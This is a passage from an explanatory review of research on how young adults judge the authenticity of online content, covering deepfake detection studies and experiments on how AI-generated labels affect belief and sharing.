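Popular comments can also be jokes or expressions of what the audience already thinks. Viewers of a partisan account are likely to push agreement to the top and leave a correction far below it. The account's owner can also delete comments. A new video may have no useful comments yet, so people who see it in its first hour have less to go on than those who see it the next day. Viewers who take the absence of objections as a sign that a video is genuine will be wrong most often in these cases. They can also wrongly doubt a genuine video, because people can confidently comment "this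 is AI" without consequence.

### Believing a post because the feed chose it

Anter and Kümpel raise the possibility that users find a post credible merely because the algorithm recommended it. They base this on research in which TikTok users described its recommendations as accurate and even important to their identity. Their own interviews offer little support for the idea, since participants were sceptical of TikTok in general and didn't assume its posts were credible.

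In *Putting trust to the test*, Schellewald (2025) followed 30 young adults in the UK for a year in 2020 and 2021. They came to trust the TikTok algorithm to help them relax and keep them entertained. One participant, Tanja, a student with a part-time job and family duties, used the app for short "breather breaks". Someone can trust a feed to find videos they will enjoy without trusting it to find true ones.

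Other researchers have studied a stronger feeling called algorithmic conspirituality, the sense that an algorithm, as if linked to a higher power, delivers messages meant for the viewer personally. A genre of TikTok videos expresses this idea, including one that told viewers "The algorithm wants you to follow your dreams". Cotter, Ritchart and colleagues examined both belief and disbelief in the idea in *If you’re reading this, it’s meant for you*. One of them, Ankolika De, said in an interview with Penn State that well-timed videos can feel uniquely relevant even to users who understand algorithms rationally.

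The feeling might matter most for claims about the viewer. A video that lists signs of ADHD, for example, may seem more convincing if the feed appears to have picked it for a reason. *Algorithmic conspirituality* (2025) links the phenomenon to possible persuasion about ADHD and mental health, but its argument is theoretical. These studies don't compare belief in the same claim with and without a recommendation. People may also believe what their feeds show them simply because a personalised feed picks videos that suit their interests and often their opinions. People tend to believe such videos wherever they find them.

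Better evidence that people trust a platform's selection comes from search. Some of the low-trust interviewees in *Snap judgements* believed that platforms employed experts to pick reliable sources by hand, and an American participant thought Google put reputable sources first. Others drew the opposite conclusion, including a Brazilian woman who distrusted one outlet because it always came top. These participants were of all ages, and most of those who trusted the order of results were looking at a search page. Search engines are meant to answer questions, which few people expect of a TikTok feed.

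### Feeds full of AI-made video

Viewers who know that a feed contains a lot of AI-made video might be more doubtful of everything in it. So far the evidence is more about worry than belief. The Reuters Institute found that 62% of people across 48 countries were concerned in 2026 about what is real and what is fake online, up four points in a year. Concern rose by at least four points in every Western European country surveyed, and by nine in Belgium. The institute links this to growing worries about deepfakes, political misinformation and "AI slop" (mass-produced AI content). The figures cover all ages, and the survey didn't test whether worried people believe fewer of the posts they see.

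Trust in social media doesn't always fall when people worry about fakes. The UK regulator Ofcom found that 12-to-15-year-olds' trust in news on social media rose from 45% to 52% in 2025, and the oldest of them will be 18 in 2028. That was before the latest rise in concern. Perhaps young people worry about fakes in general but not about their own feeds. Social media use isn't falling either, and the Reuters Institute concludes that convenience matters more to people than confidence.

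Starting with more doubt wouldn't necessarily make young adults better judges. Suppose the viewer in the earlier example came to think that only half of YouTube's news videos were accurate. Her belief in the unknown presenter would drop from 89% to 67%, whether or not his report was true. To judge better, she would need a cue that distinguishes true videos from false ones better than a calm voice and a studio do.

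## The content itself: looking and listening for signs of AI

Viewers who are still unsure after checking the account or the app can look at the video itself. They can learn little from a calm presenter in a studio, but they might learn more from a hand with six fingers or a voice that lags behind the lips. Researchers call such faults, which appear when software gets a detail wrong, artefacts. An artefact can show that AI made or altered a video, but not that the claim in it is false.

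### What people inspect

In *AI and authenticity*, Lao, Hirvonen and Larsson (2025) showed two deepfakes to 20 Finnish pupils aged 14 and 15 and asked them whether each was authentic and how they could tell. One showed the North Korean leader Kim Jong-Un giving a speech about democracy. The other showed Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in a kind of spaceship.

Most pupils judged the videos by how they looked. One noticed that Kim "wasn't blinking", and another looked at the neck, where face-swapping software usually stops. One saw that Zuckerberg's mouth didn't match his words. Some thought Kim's voice sounded wrong, and one pointed out that the kind of spaceship shown doesn't exist yet. Two doubted that Kim could speak such fluent English. Four felt something was off but couldn't explain why. One took out his phone to compare Kim's voice with earlier videos, but the pupils mostly relied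 on the videos themselves.

The interviews took place in 2021, so they can't show how well today's young adults would spot a current fake. The pupils were also spending a week at a university learning about AI, which probably made them more suspicious. The study does still show how people judge a video. Checking whether a scene is plausible may stay useful for longer than looking for artefacts, at least if the viewer knows something about the speaker. Better software can fix the blinking and the edge at the neck, but Kim would still be unlikely to criticise democracy in fluent English. A careful forger can get round a plausibility check by choosing something the speaker might well say.

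Written posts give readers less to inspect. Some people in the four-country study of news cues looked for spelling mistakes, but AI-written text seldom contains any, so correct spelling is now weak evidence of a careful author.

People also need time to search for faults, and someone scrolling through a feed may never watch a clip twice. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 40 adults (average age 30.5) as they watched five-second clips twice. Half the clips were real, and half came from Google's video generator Veo 3.1. On the first viewing, people looked more at whatever stood out in the picture. On the second, their gaze followed these features less closely, which the researchers had expected if people were searching for anomalies.

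### Four videos, ages 21 to 35

Neo, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering strategies for identifying deepfakes*, tested 195 people aged 21 to 35, a range that overlaps with young adulthood. Each watched two real videos and two deepfakes, drawn at random from a pool of 20. After each video, they said whether it was real and ticked the strategies they had used to decide. Of the participants, 73% judged at least three of the four videos correctly, compared with about 31% expected from guessing. More participants recognised both real videos (65%) than both deepfakes (53%).

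Neo and colleagues counted how often participants used each strategy when they were right and when they were wrong. Together, these counts show how common each strategy was for deepfakes and how often it accompanied a correct answer.

| Strategy | Share of deepfake judgements that used it | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition and emotions | 70% | 74% |
| Expressions, gestures and movement | 69% | 75% |
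| Voice | 69% | 68% |
| Facial features | 62% | 71% |
| Colour and lighting | 27% | 72% |
| Editing and camera work | 25% | 68% |
| Consulting several sources | 21% | 70% |
| Asking other people | 19% | 72% |

Participants used intuition more than three times as often as they consulted several sources. Neo and colleagues suggest that participants were confident in their own ability. They also cite earlier research in which consulting several sources made correct answers more likely, but no strategy in their own table did much better than the others. However, participants could tick several strategies for the same video, and they may have turned to outside sources mainly when a video was difficult.

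The accuracy figures probably overstate how well participants can detect deepfakes. Participants could rewatch each video, and the deepfakes were already public. Some were well known, such as the one of Barack Obama warning about fake news, so some participants may have recognised the video rather than spotted a fault.

A larger study of still portraits gives a clearer idea of which visual cues help. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits, half of them AI-made, and ticked the cues they had used. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the answers. About 69% of participants said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, 65% had looked at texture and 49% had gone by feeling. Of the nine visual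 cues, only texture was linked to higher accuracy, by just 3.8 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and device. People who said they had looked at the eyes or at garbled text did worse than those who hadn't.

### How often people are right

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between two kinds of error. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that people correctly call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items they wrongly call AI.

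Suppose two students each judge ten AI-made clips and ten real ones. Mia labels eight of the AI-made clips and six of the real ones as AI, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 60%. Jonas labels four of the AI-made clips and two of the real ones as AI, so his rates are 40% and 20%. Both judged 12 of the 20 clips correctly, but Mia would doubt most real clips, while Jonas would believe most AI-made ones.

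Several recent studies report both rates. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested an estimated 118 student volunteers on five-second clips of people speaking, including some from seven recent generators. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged real and AI-made videos of crises and could also answer "uncertain".

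| Study | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, no sound | 62% | 37% |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, no sound | 53% | 24% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis events | 60% | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 85% | 14% |

Shykula and colleagues overstate their result when they describe a 53% hit rate as barely above chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The students called 53% of the AI-made clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, whereas guessing would have produced similar rates for both. Counting real and AI-made clips equally, they were right about 64% of the time, with 62% for the everyday scenes and 66% for the crisis videos. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60% accuracy among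 87 people. In these tests, people judged recent AI video better than chance but still got more than a third of clips wrong.

When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, the students called the result fake 25% of the time, about as often as they called real footage fake. They called Grok Imagine's versions fake 77% of the time.

People did much better on the portraits, and participants in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time. But the AI portraits came from two generators available in July 2025, and the participants had chosen to take a scored online test. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately picked difficult Midjourney images, and his 165 users were right only 54% of the time. The choice of images probably explains much of the difference in accuracy.

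The evidence on voice and text is older. Kim and Kim cite a 2024 study in which people in several countries often found AI-generated audio and text nearly indistinguishable from human work. Silent video tests can't provide newer evidence on voice, and they remove a cue people often use. In the study of 21-to-35-year-olds, participants most often relied on voice when they correctly recognised real videos. Adding sound could help viewers if the voice is stilted, or mislead them if it's a good clone.

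People are also poor judges of their own skill. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% of the videos right but had expected to get 59%. The most accurate quarter got 82% right but had expected 64%. Participants whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share videos they thought were human-made.

### Why artefacts become less useful

An artefact is a useful cue only if it appears more often in AI-made content than in real content. As developers improve their software, familiar artefacts become rarer or disappear.

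In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) catalogued the faults in 500 AI-made faces, 100 from each of five generators. Odd teeth appeared in more than a fifth of the images from StyleGAN3, released in 2021, and in none from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. But most Stable Diffusion faces had overly smooth skin, and more than a fifth of the GPT-5 faces had overly smooth hair. This helps explain why the researchers found that images from newer generators weren't always harder to spot.

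An outdated cue can do more harm than having no cue. Someone who has learned that AI gets teeth wrong may see perfect teeth and conclude that a photo is real. A viewer who had never heard the tip wouldn't make that mistake.

Faults are also harder to see on a real feed than in a laboratory. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people became less accurate once images had passed through the internet or been re-digitised. In the portrait study, phone users were 3.65 percentage points less accurate than computer users. Participants chose their own device, so the smaller screen may not be the only reason.

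### How faults and polish affect belief

A visible fault can make accurate content less believable. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments run in 2023 with US adults, whose average age was 41 to 44. Participants watched a video of a presenter explaining viruses and rated its accuracy, authenticity and believability from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, the researchers laid a ghostly copy of the picture over the original, and average credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8. In the second, they tried a fainter ghost image, an echo on the voice and a one-second delay in the sound. None of these significantly lowered credibility compared with the original video. In the third, they replaced the presenter's face, voice, or both with AI versions. Only replacing both significantly lowered credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64.

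Even the fully synthetic version was rated well above the middle of the scale. Only 54% of its viewers thought it had been altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. In all three experiments, people who suspected an alteration tended to find the video less credible. The presenter gave the same information about viruses in every version, so viewers who doubted that information because of a fake face were mistaken.

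The opposite error is to believe a claim because the picture looks real. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025), 212 US adults, aged 42 on average, saw 20 AI images with false headlines and 20 real photos with true ones. They rated each image's realism before they saw the headline, and later rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism. Belief was also higher when participants thought the image gave strong evidence for the headline. The researchers didn't assign realism at random, so other differences between the images may explain part of the link.

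A convincing picture may make a claim more believable because it seems to show the event happening. Viewers may also still associate a professional look with professional work. *When seeing is no longer believing*, the researchers' own newspaper account in TBS Graduates, describes focus groups in which 50 Bangladeshis aged 18 to 25 judged truth mainly by how professional the content looked. Participants trusted sharp images, natural lighting and familiar news formats, and many admitted assuming that polished content must be accurate. Many knew that AI can produce fakes but kept using the same cues. Some had also begun to doubt genuine content.

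### Whether training helps

People can learn to spot AI-made content better. Guo, Jia and colleagues trained 524 people to recognise the faults the researchers had catalogued. Accuracy rose significantly in most conditions, and training on a particular generator's faults usually improved it more than general advice did. When 342 participants took another test five months later, their accuracy hadn't fallen significantly.

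Short training can also help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), an expert spent 30 minutes showing intelligence analysts patterns in 50 AI-made images and seven real ones. Afterwards, the analysts were better at telling the two kinds apart. But they examine evidence for a living, so the same training might help less for students who are scrolling casually.

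Training can also just make people more suspicious, in which case they would catch more fakes but also mistake more real content for AI. Some earlier courses improved detection of deepfakes without helping people recognise real images. In the tests for *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, training with a few examples raised accuracy from 42% to 56% on AI images and from 78% to 82% on real ones.

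Other efforts have achieved little. Guo, Jia and colleagues cite a study in which telling people about visible faults barely improved their performance, and Pavão's users improved only slightly over repeated attempts. Practice with examples and feedback seems more promising than a list of tips. But even if people remember a generator's faults for five months, its successor may no longer have them.

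Looking harder at a picture may also help people judge the claim beside it, if only a little. Guo, Zhong and Hu compared their participants with a separate group of 150 who rated the headlines without first rating the images. On a 10-point scale, belief in false headlines averaged 4.14 among those who had rated the images and 4.41 among those who hadn't. Belief in true headlines was almost the same in both groups, so discernment was about 0.3 points higher among those who had rated the images. However, the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random. All the false headlines also came with AI images, so the study didn't test whether examining a picture helps when a false claim comes with a real photograph.

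## What an AI label does to belief in the content that carries it

Viewers don't have to search a video for faults if the post carries an AI label, a notice saying that AI made or altered the content. An accurate label is also more reliable than their own judgment, since people misjudge more than a third of clips in tests with recent AI video. But viewers still have to decide what the label means for the video's claim.

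### Labels on a feed

Young adults see AI labels in several forms. Creators can declare that they used AI, and platforms can label content when they detect it. On TikTok, the label for content declared by its creator has read "Creator labeled as AI-generated", and the label added by the platform has read "AI-generated", as Altay and Gilardi (2024) note in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Facebook and Instagram planned a vaguer label, "AI info". News outlets may name an AI system in the byline or add a sentence about its role. Schemes such as Content Credentials store information about an item's origin in machine-readable form, which helps viewers only if the app displays it.

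In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly described how they handled AI-made content, and labelling was among the most common measures. The other platforms relied on their general rules.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 but applying in stages, requires providers of generative AI to mark its output and certain kinds of AI-made media to carry labels. China's labelling rules go further, covering all AI-made content in any public space online. Gao and colleagues knew of no other country with nationwide rules that strict.

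### Whether people see the label

A label can't affect people who overlook it. Experiments probably overstate how many people notice labels, because participants have to rate each post and some researchers exclude people who can't say afterwards whether there was a label.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner below each image, and some participants said they hadn't noticed it at first. The researchers expect people to miss more labels on a real feed, where posts compete for attention.

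The average effect in an experiment includes people who overlooked the label, so it understates the effect on those who saw it. Suppose a label lowers belief by 0.21 units on average and a fifth of participants missed it. The effect on those who saw it would then be about 0.26. If only a third of people noticed the same label in their feeds, the average effect there would be about 0.09, even with the same effect on those who noticed it.

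### Process labels and harm labels

A platform can put a process label such as "AI-generated" on content showing a cartoon cat or a fake arrest without deciding whether the content is misleading. It can add a harm label such as "Misleading" only after someone has judged the claim.

Some AI labels do more than state the content's origin. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, quote one from Chinese platforms that reads "Content Suspected to be AI-Generated, Please Discern Carefully". The first half is about origin, but the second sounds like a warning about the content.

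Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds in two experiments with US adults, whose ages roughly matched those of the population. The first took place in October 2023 with 3,223 people and the second that December with 4,356. Each participant saw one post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. One image implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, answered unrelated questions meant to draw their attention away from the label, and then rated their belief in the post's claim.

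In the first experiment, a post carried either no label or one of four: "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". In the second, labels described the image as AI-generated or as edited or digitally altered, warned that it might mislead people, or did both.

The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.21 standard deviations moves a typical participant from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 42nd.

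| Effect compared with no label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, all labels together | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Willingness to share, all labels together | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to comment, all labels together | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Willingness to share, "AI-generated" label alone | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |

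Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, though the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second, labels that combined "AI-generated" with the warning lowered belief by 0.34. This combined effect was no larger than the sum of the two parts' separate effects and, if anything, was slightly smaller.

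The "AI-generated" label on its own hardly affected sharing. People share posts for reasons besides accuracy, and someone who learns that a picture of the president as a Buddhist is AI-made may find it just as funny. They may also assume their friends will see the label. Sharing was self-reported, so the experiments can't show what participants would have done on their own accounts.

Participants also seem to have used the process label to judge whether the content was true, which the label doesn't address. On average, they said that all the labels, including "AI-generated", had helped them at least somewhat to understand whether the content was true. The inference helped them in this case because every image was misleading. The lack of true posts is also the main limit of the experiments, because the researchers couldn't measure how well participants told true posts from misleading ones.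 A label that made people doubt everything would have produced the same results.

### Labels on arguments

A label had no detectable effect when the content was an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026) gave 1,601 US adults of various ages an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes or importing medicines. They chose issues that people seldom discuss and don't hold fixed views on, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. They told a third of participants that an expert AI model wrote the text, told another third that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

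The messages moved participants' support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about 1.7 points less to about 2 points more, so the label probably cancelled at most about a fifth of the messages' effect. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but that could also be chance. The labels made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

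Disbelief in the labels can't explain this result, because 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it was right about who wrote the message. But the label may have been less surprising than it seems. Among participants who saw no label, 31% already thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest weren't sure.

AI labels probably affect images and arguments differently because people use the two for different purposes. A photograph of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened. Once viewers learn that AI made the picture, they lose that evidence, and the post often offers no other. An argument for paying student athletes gives reasons that readers can weigh regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that logical, fact-based messages may be especially resistant to labels. They expect that a label might do more harm to a message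 that imitates a personal, human appeal.

The two studies differ in other ways, though. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, many of them of startling events, while the policy messages used by Gallegos and colleagues were accurate and fairly dry. Belief in an event is also a different outcome from support for a policy. And Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert AI model" rather than using a plain "AI-generated" label. The word "expert" may have added as much authority as "AI" took away. They acknowledge that a more neutral or sceptical wording could have a different effect, and that the answers reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024.

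### Headlines and news articles

Headlines fall between pictures and arguments because they make a factual claim but give almost no reasons for it. Altay and Gilardi ran an early test in August and September 2023 with 1,976 US adults, whose average age was 40. Participants saw 16 headlines, half true and half false, each in a version written by a person or by ChatGPT.

The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, averaged over perceived accuracy and willingness to share. The label "False" lowered them by 9.33 points, so people didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But they marked down headlines with the AI label whether they were true or false, and even when a person had written them, so the label makes readers slightly more sceptical without helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

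Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as more accurate than the human ones, which suggests that the penalty had little to do with the writing.

For images in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label had more than half the effect of the "False" label, compared with less than a third for headlines. This fits the idea that an AI label lowers belief more when the content serves as evidence. The difference may also reflect wording, since the "False" label on the images mentioned a review by independent fact-checkers without reporting what they found.

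More recent work on text mostly finds little or no difference in credibility between AI-attributed and human-attributed content. In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) attributed news articles and social media posts to either AI or a person. Participants rated both kinds of author about equally credible, except that they rated social media posts slightly higher when attributed to a person. They relied on similar cues, and a similar number of them, in both cases. Their earlier attitudes to AI did not affect their ratings.

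Two reviews of research on news seem to disagree about whether people find news less credible when it is attributed to AI. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviews 47 studies, most of which compared news attributed to AI with news attributed to journalists. Of the 28 with a clear result on credibility, eight found no difference, nine found that the difference depended on circumstances such as the topic, six found news attributed to AI more credible, and five found news attributed to journalists more credible. Only ten of the 47 studies dealt with explicit notices such as labels and bylines. Five of these had a usable result on credibility, and none found a clear drop.

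Kim, Lee and Park, by contrast, found in a meta-analysis of 31 studies that people rated both the message and its source as less credible when news was labelled as AI-made, a small but statistically significant difference.

The two results are compatible. Licenji and Hoxha counted how many studies pointed each way, and small studies often find no difference because they can't detect a small one. The typical study in their review had about 336 participants. A study that splits that many people into two groups will more often than not miss an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, and the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in misleading images by 0.14. Pooling many such studies can reveal a small effect that most of them missed. The ten studies of notices also don't appear to include Altay and Gilardi's experiments, which did find a drop.

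The meta-analysis compares an AI label with a human label, but on a feed the usual alternative to an AI label is no label. Some of the measured penalty may therefore reflect extra credibility given to a named human author. The penalty was also larger when a person had actually written the article. Perhaps readers sense that AI-written text is impersonal and discount it whatever the label says, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

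### When a label blurs true and false

The most worrying result comes from a Chinese experiment in which an AI label lowered belief in correct science posts and raised it in false ones. From March to May 2024, 433 people of various ages each rated eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, basing four on expert articles that debunk rumours and four on the rumours themselves. Randomly selected posts carried a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The researchers removed account names and like counts, and told participants in advance that some posts were wrong.

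On a scale from 1 to 5, the label lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points. It raised the credibility of false posts by an amount that is less clear from the published coefficients, though the most natural reading is about 0.71 points. The table applies these changes to invented starting values within the range the researchers used to select their posts.

| | Correct posts | False posts | Discernment |
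|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.80 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| AI label | 3.59 | 2.71 | 0.88 |

Discernment would fall by half, which would leave readers much worse at telling good health advice from bad.

The researchers attribute the rise in belief in the false posts to the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are objective. They attribute the fall for the correct posts to the loss of a human expert and a common view of AI as competent but cold. Neither explanation shows why the label affected the two kinds of post differently. Nobody told participants which posts were correct, so if the label made AI seem objective, it should have helped the correct posts too. The researchers suggest that the false posts looked like plain facts, which people trust machines to get right, while the correct ones depended on careful explanation, which people expect from humans. That is possible, but they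 would have to vary style and truth separately to test it.

The more negative participants' attitudes to AI were, the more the label reduced belief in correct posts. The label increased belief in false posts, and negative attitudes weakened this effect for posts about food but not for posts about disease.

A simpler explanation may be that the label made people less sure of their first impression, so they moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Ratings of correct posts, which started high, would then fall, and ratings of false posts, which started low, would rise. The researchers had picked posts that people in a pretest found clearly credible or clearly doubtful, so ratings had room to move in both directions. A false post that most people believe would be a good test of this explanation, because the label should lower belief in it if the explanation is right.

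Li and Yang's experiment is the best check on the result, because they recruited from the same Chinese survey panel in April 2024 and also used health content. Of the 800 participants, 24% were aged 18 to 25 and 59% were 30 or older. Each person read two news reports and two advertisements, with one accurate and one inaccurate item of each type. Half saw all four items with a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI", and the other half saw them without the label.

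The label made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, accurate items averaged 5.31 with the label and 5.33 without it, while inaccurate items averaged 4.18 with it and 4.17 without it. Discernment, the gap between the two averages, was 1.13 with the label and 1.16 without it. Given the number of participants, the label could have reduced discernment by up to about 0.2 points, but it is very unlikely to have halved it.

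These figures also weaken the simpler explanation that labels generally push ratings towards the middle. If they did, belief in the accurate news report should have fallen noticeably, but it averaged 5.67 with the label and 5.68 without. The first team also suggested that their results differed from Western findings because Chinese people are optimistic about AI. The figures make that explanation less convincing too, since Li and Yang's participants were also Chinese.

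The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. In the first, people saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, so the red notice stood out, whereas Li and Yang's participants saw only one kind. Li and Yang also recruited the labelled group first and the other group afterwards, which is a weaker design than random assignment. Their participants did show a faint version of the same pattern in sharing, as those who saw the label were slightly less willing to share accurate items and slightly more willing to share inaccurate ones. But the large reversal in belief is still a single result, and Li and Yang did not find it in a similar study.

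### Labels on videos

Most of this research uses still images or text, but young adults see a lot of video. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which 617 Chinese students aged 18 to 25 watched a video made with OpenAI's Sora about the Pomodoro Technique, a way of dividing study time into timed blocks. The video was either sharp or blurry, with or without an "AI-generated" label in the corner.

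The label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.21 points on a 7-point scale, according to the main reported figure. The researchers found no significant effect on trust, willingness to share the video or how risky students thought it was to rely on it. Students seemed to think the video was less authentic but not less useful. That would be sensible, since the usefulness of advice on using a timer doesn't depend on whether a camera filmed it.

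The label may have lowered trust slightly after all. The statistical model has one estimate for the label and another for the added effect of combining it with a sharp picture, so the first seems to describe only the blurry version. On that reading, the label lowered trust by 0.13 points for the blurry version and 0.27 points for the sharp one. The average drop, about 0.20 points, would probably be statistically significant.

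The researchers defined perceived authenticity as a judgement of whether the content is genuine, accurate and unmanipulated, which is broader than believing that an event took place. A label saying that AI made the video almost tells students that it was manipulated. Some of the drop may simply show that students had read the label. The researchers had made sure of this by excluding people who clearly misidentified which version they saw.

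*From AI labels to trust* (Fu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), published four months later by different authors at a different university, describes an experiment with the same video topic, the same number of participants in every group and the same coefficients to three decimal places as the first paper. Two independent experiments would not produce identical figures, so the second paper adds no confirmation. It also gives average authenticity ratings of 4.92 without the label and 4.21 with it, a difference about twice as large as the gap implied by the coefficients. Until someone explains the overlap, this is weak evidence about labelled video, even though the sample fits young adults better than almost any other.

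### Wording and detail

"AI-generated" can mean anything from light editing by AI to an article written entirely by AI. Altay and Gilardi tested whether this ambiguity explains the penalty for labelled headlines. In March 2024, they showed ten headlines to 3,003 adults in the US and UK, again with an average age of 40. Some participants saw the label without an explanation. Others first read one of three definitions: AI had polished a journalist's text, AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

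The unexplained label lowered ratings about as much as the third definition did. The label had no significant effect when it came with either of the first two definitions. People who see an unexplained "AI-generated" label on news apparently assume that no journalist was involved. The label is therefore misleading when a newsroom uses AI to tidy up its reporters' work, and a sentence about what the journalist did could prevent most of the drop in ratings. Licenji and Hoxha also conclude that scepticism is more likely when a notice implies full automation and doesn't mention human oversight, although few studies have varied the wording on its own.

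A more detailed label doesn't necessarily change belief in the content. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a label on 105 university students, 92% of them aged 18 to 22, in late 2024. The shortest said only that the image was AI-generated. The middle one also described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the picture might not accurately represent real events.

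Students found the longest of the three labels the clearest and most informative, but they found the images equally believable with each label and were no more or less willing to like or share them. Even a direct statement that the scene might not be real made no measurable difference compared with the words "AI-generated" alone, perhaps because students had already drawn that conclusion from the short label. Every AI image in the experiment carried a label, so Chen and colleagues couldn't test whether labeling an image changes how people respond to it. With only six AI images and 105 people, they could also have missed a small effect.

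What the images showed mattered more than the label. The students rated landscapes, animals and portraits about 0.45 points more believable on a 5-point scale than protests, police and robot troops. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the higher stakes of the second group. But robot troops are also less plausible than landscapes, and three pictures of each kind are too few to separate the two explanations.

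When asked what they wanted from labels, 40% of the students mentioned technical details such as the tool or model. Another 24% wanted to know whether AI had made the whole image or only part of it. Without that information, Altay and Gilardi's participants had assumed that labeled content was entirely AI-made. And 15% of the students wanted the label to explain the image's purpose, such as satire or teaching. A platform can't read that from the file, so the creator would have to supply it.

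## Content without a label: taken as real or suspected of being AI

Many AI-made posts reach young adults without a label. Viewers who notice that a post has no label may decide it's probably real, reasoning that the platform would have labelled it if AI had made it. Or they may decide it could still be AI, because platforms miss some AI-made posts and some people lie about using AI.

### What a missing label is worth

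A missing label is good evidence that a video is real only if the platform labels nearly all AI-made videos, and viewers seldom know whether theirs does. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI made 60 of the 300 videos in a viewer's feed, and the platform labels 20 of those 60 and none of the real ones. Of the 280 unlabelled videos, 40 are AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made is 14%, compared with 20% for the feed as a whole. If the platform labelled 90% of AI-made videos, the chance would be only 2%.

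Both conclusions came up in the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, the study with 24 simulated posts. Researchers at the German security centre CISPA and partner institutes spoke to 18 people from the US and the EU, six of them aged 18 to 29. One participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Another worried that people would "just blindly trust" unlabelled images. Most participants also doubted that other users would be honest about using AI.

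Researchers use the term "implied authenticity effect" for cases where seeing labels on some posts makes people believe the unlabelled ones more. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some headlines made people believe the headlines without warnings slightly more. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same possibility for AI labels, under the name "implied un-manipulated effect".

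### A test with Instagram posts

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the idea in April 2025 on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Participants were 31 on average, and 234 were 18 to 24, an unusually large group of young adults for a label experiment. Most were well educated and rated their internet skills highly.

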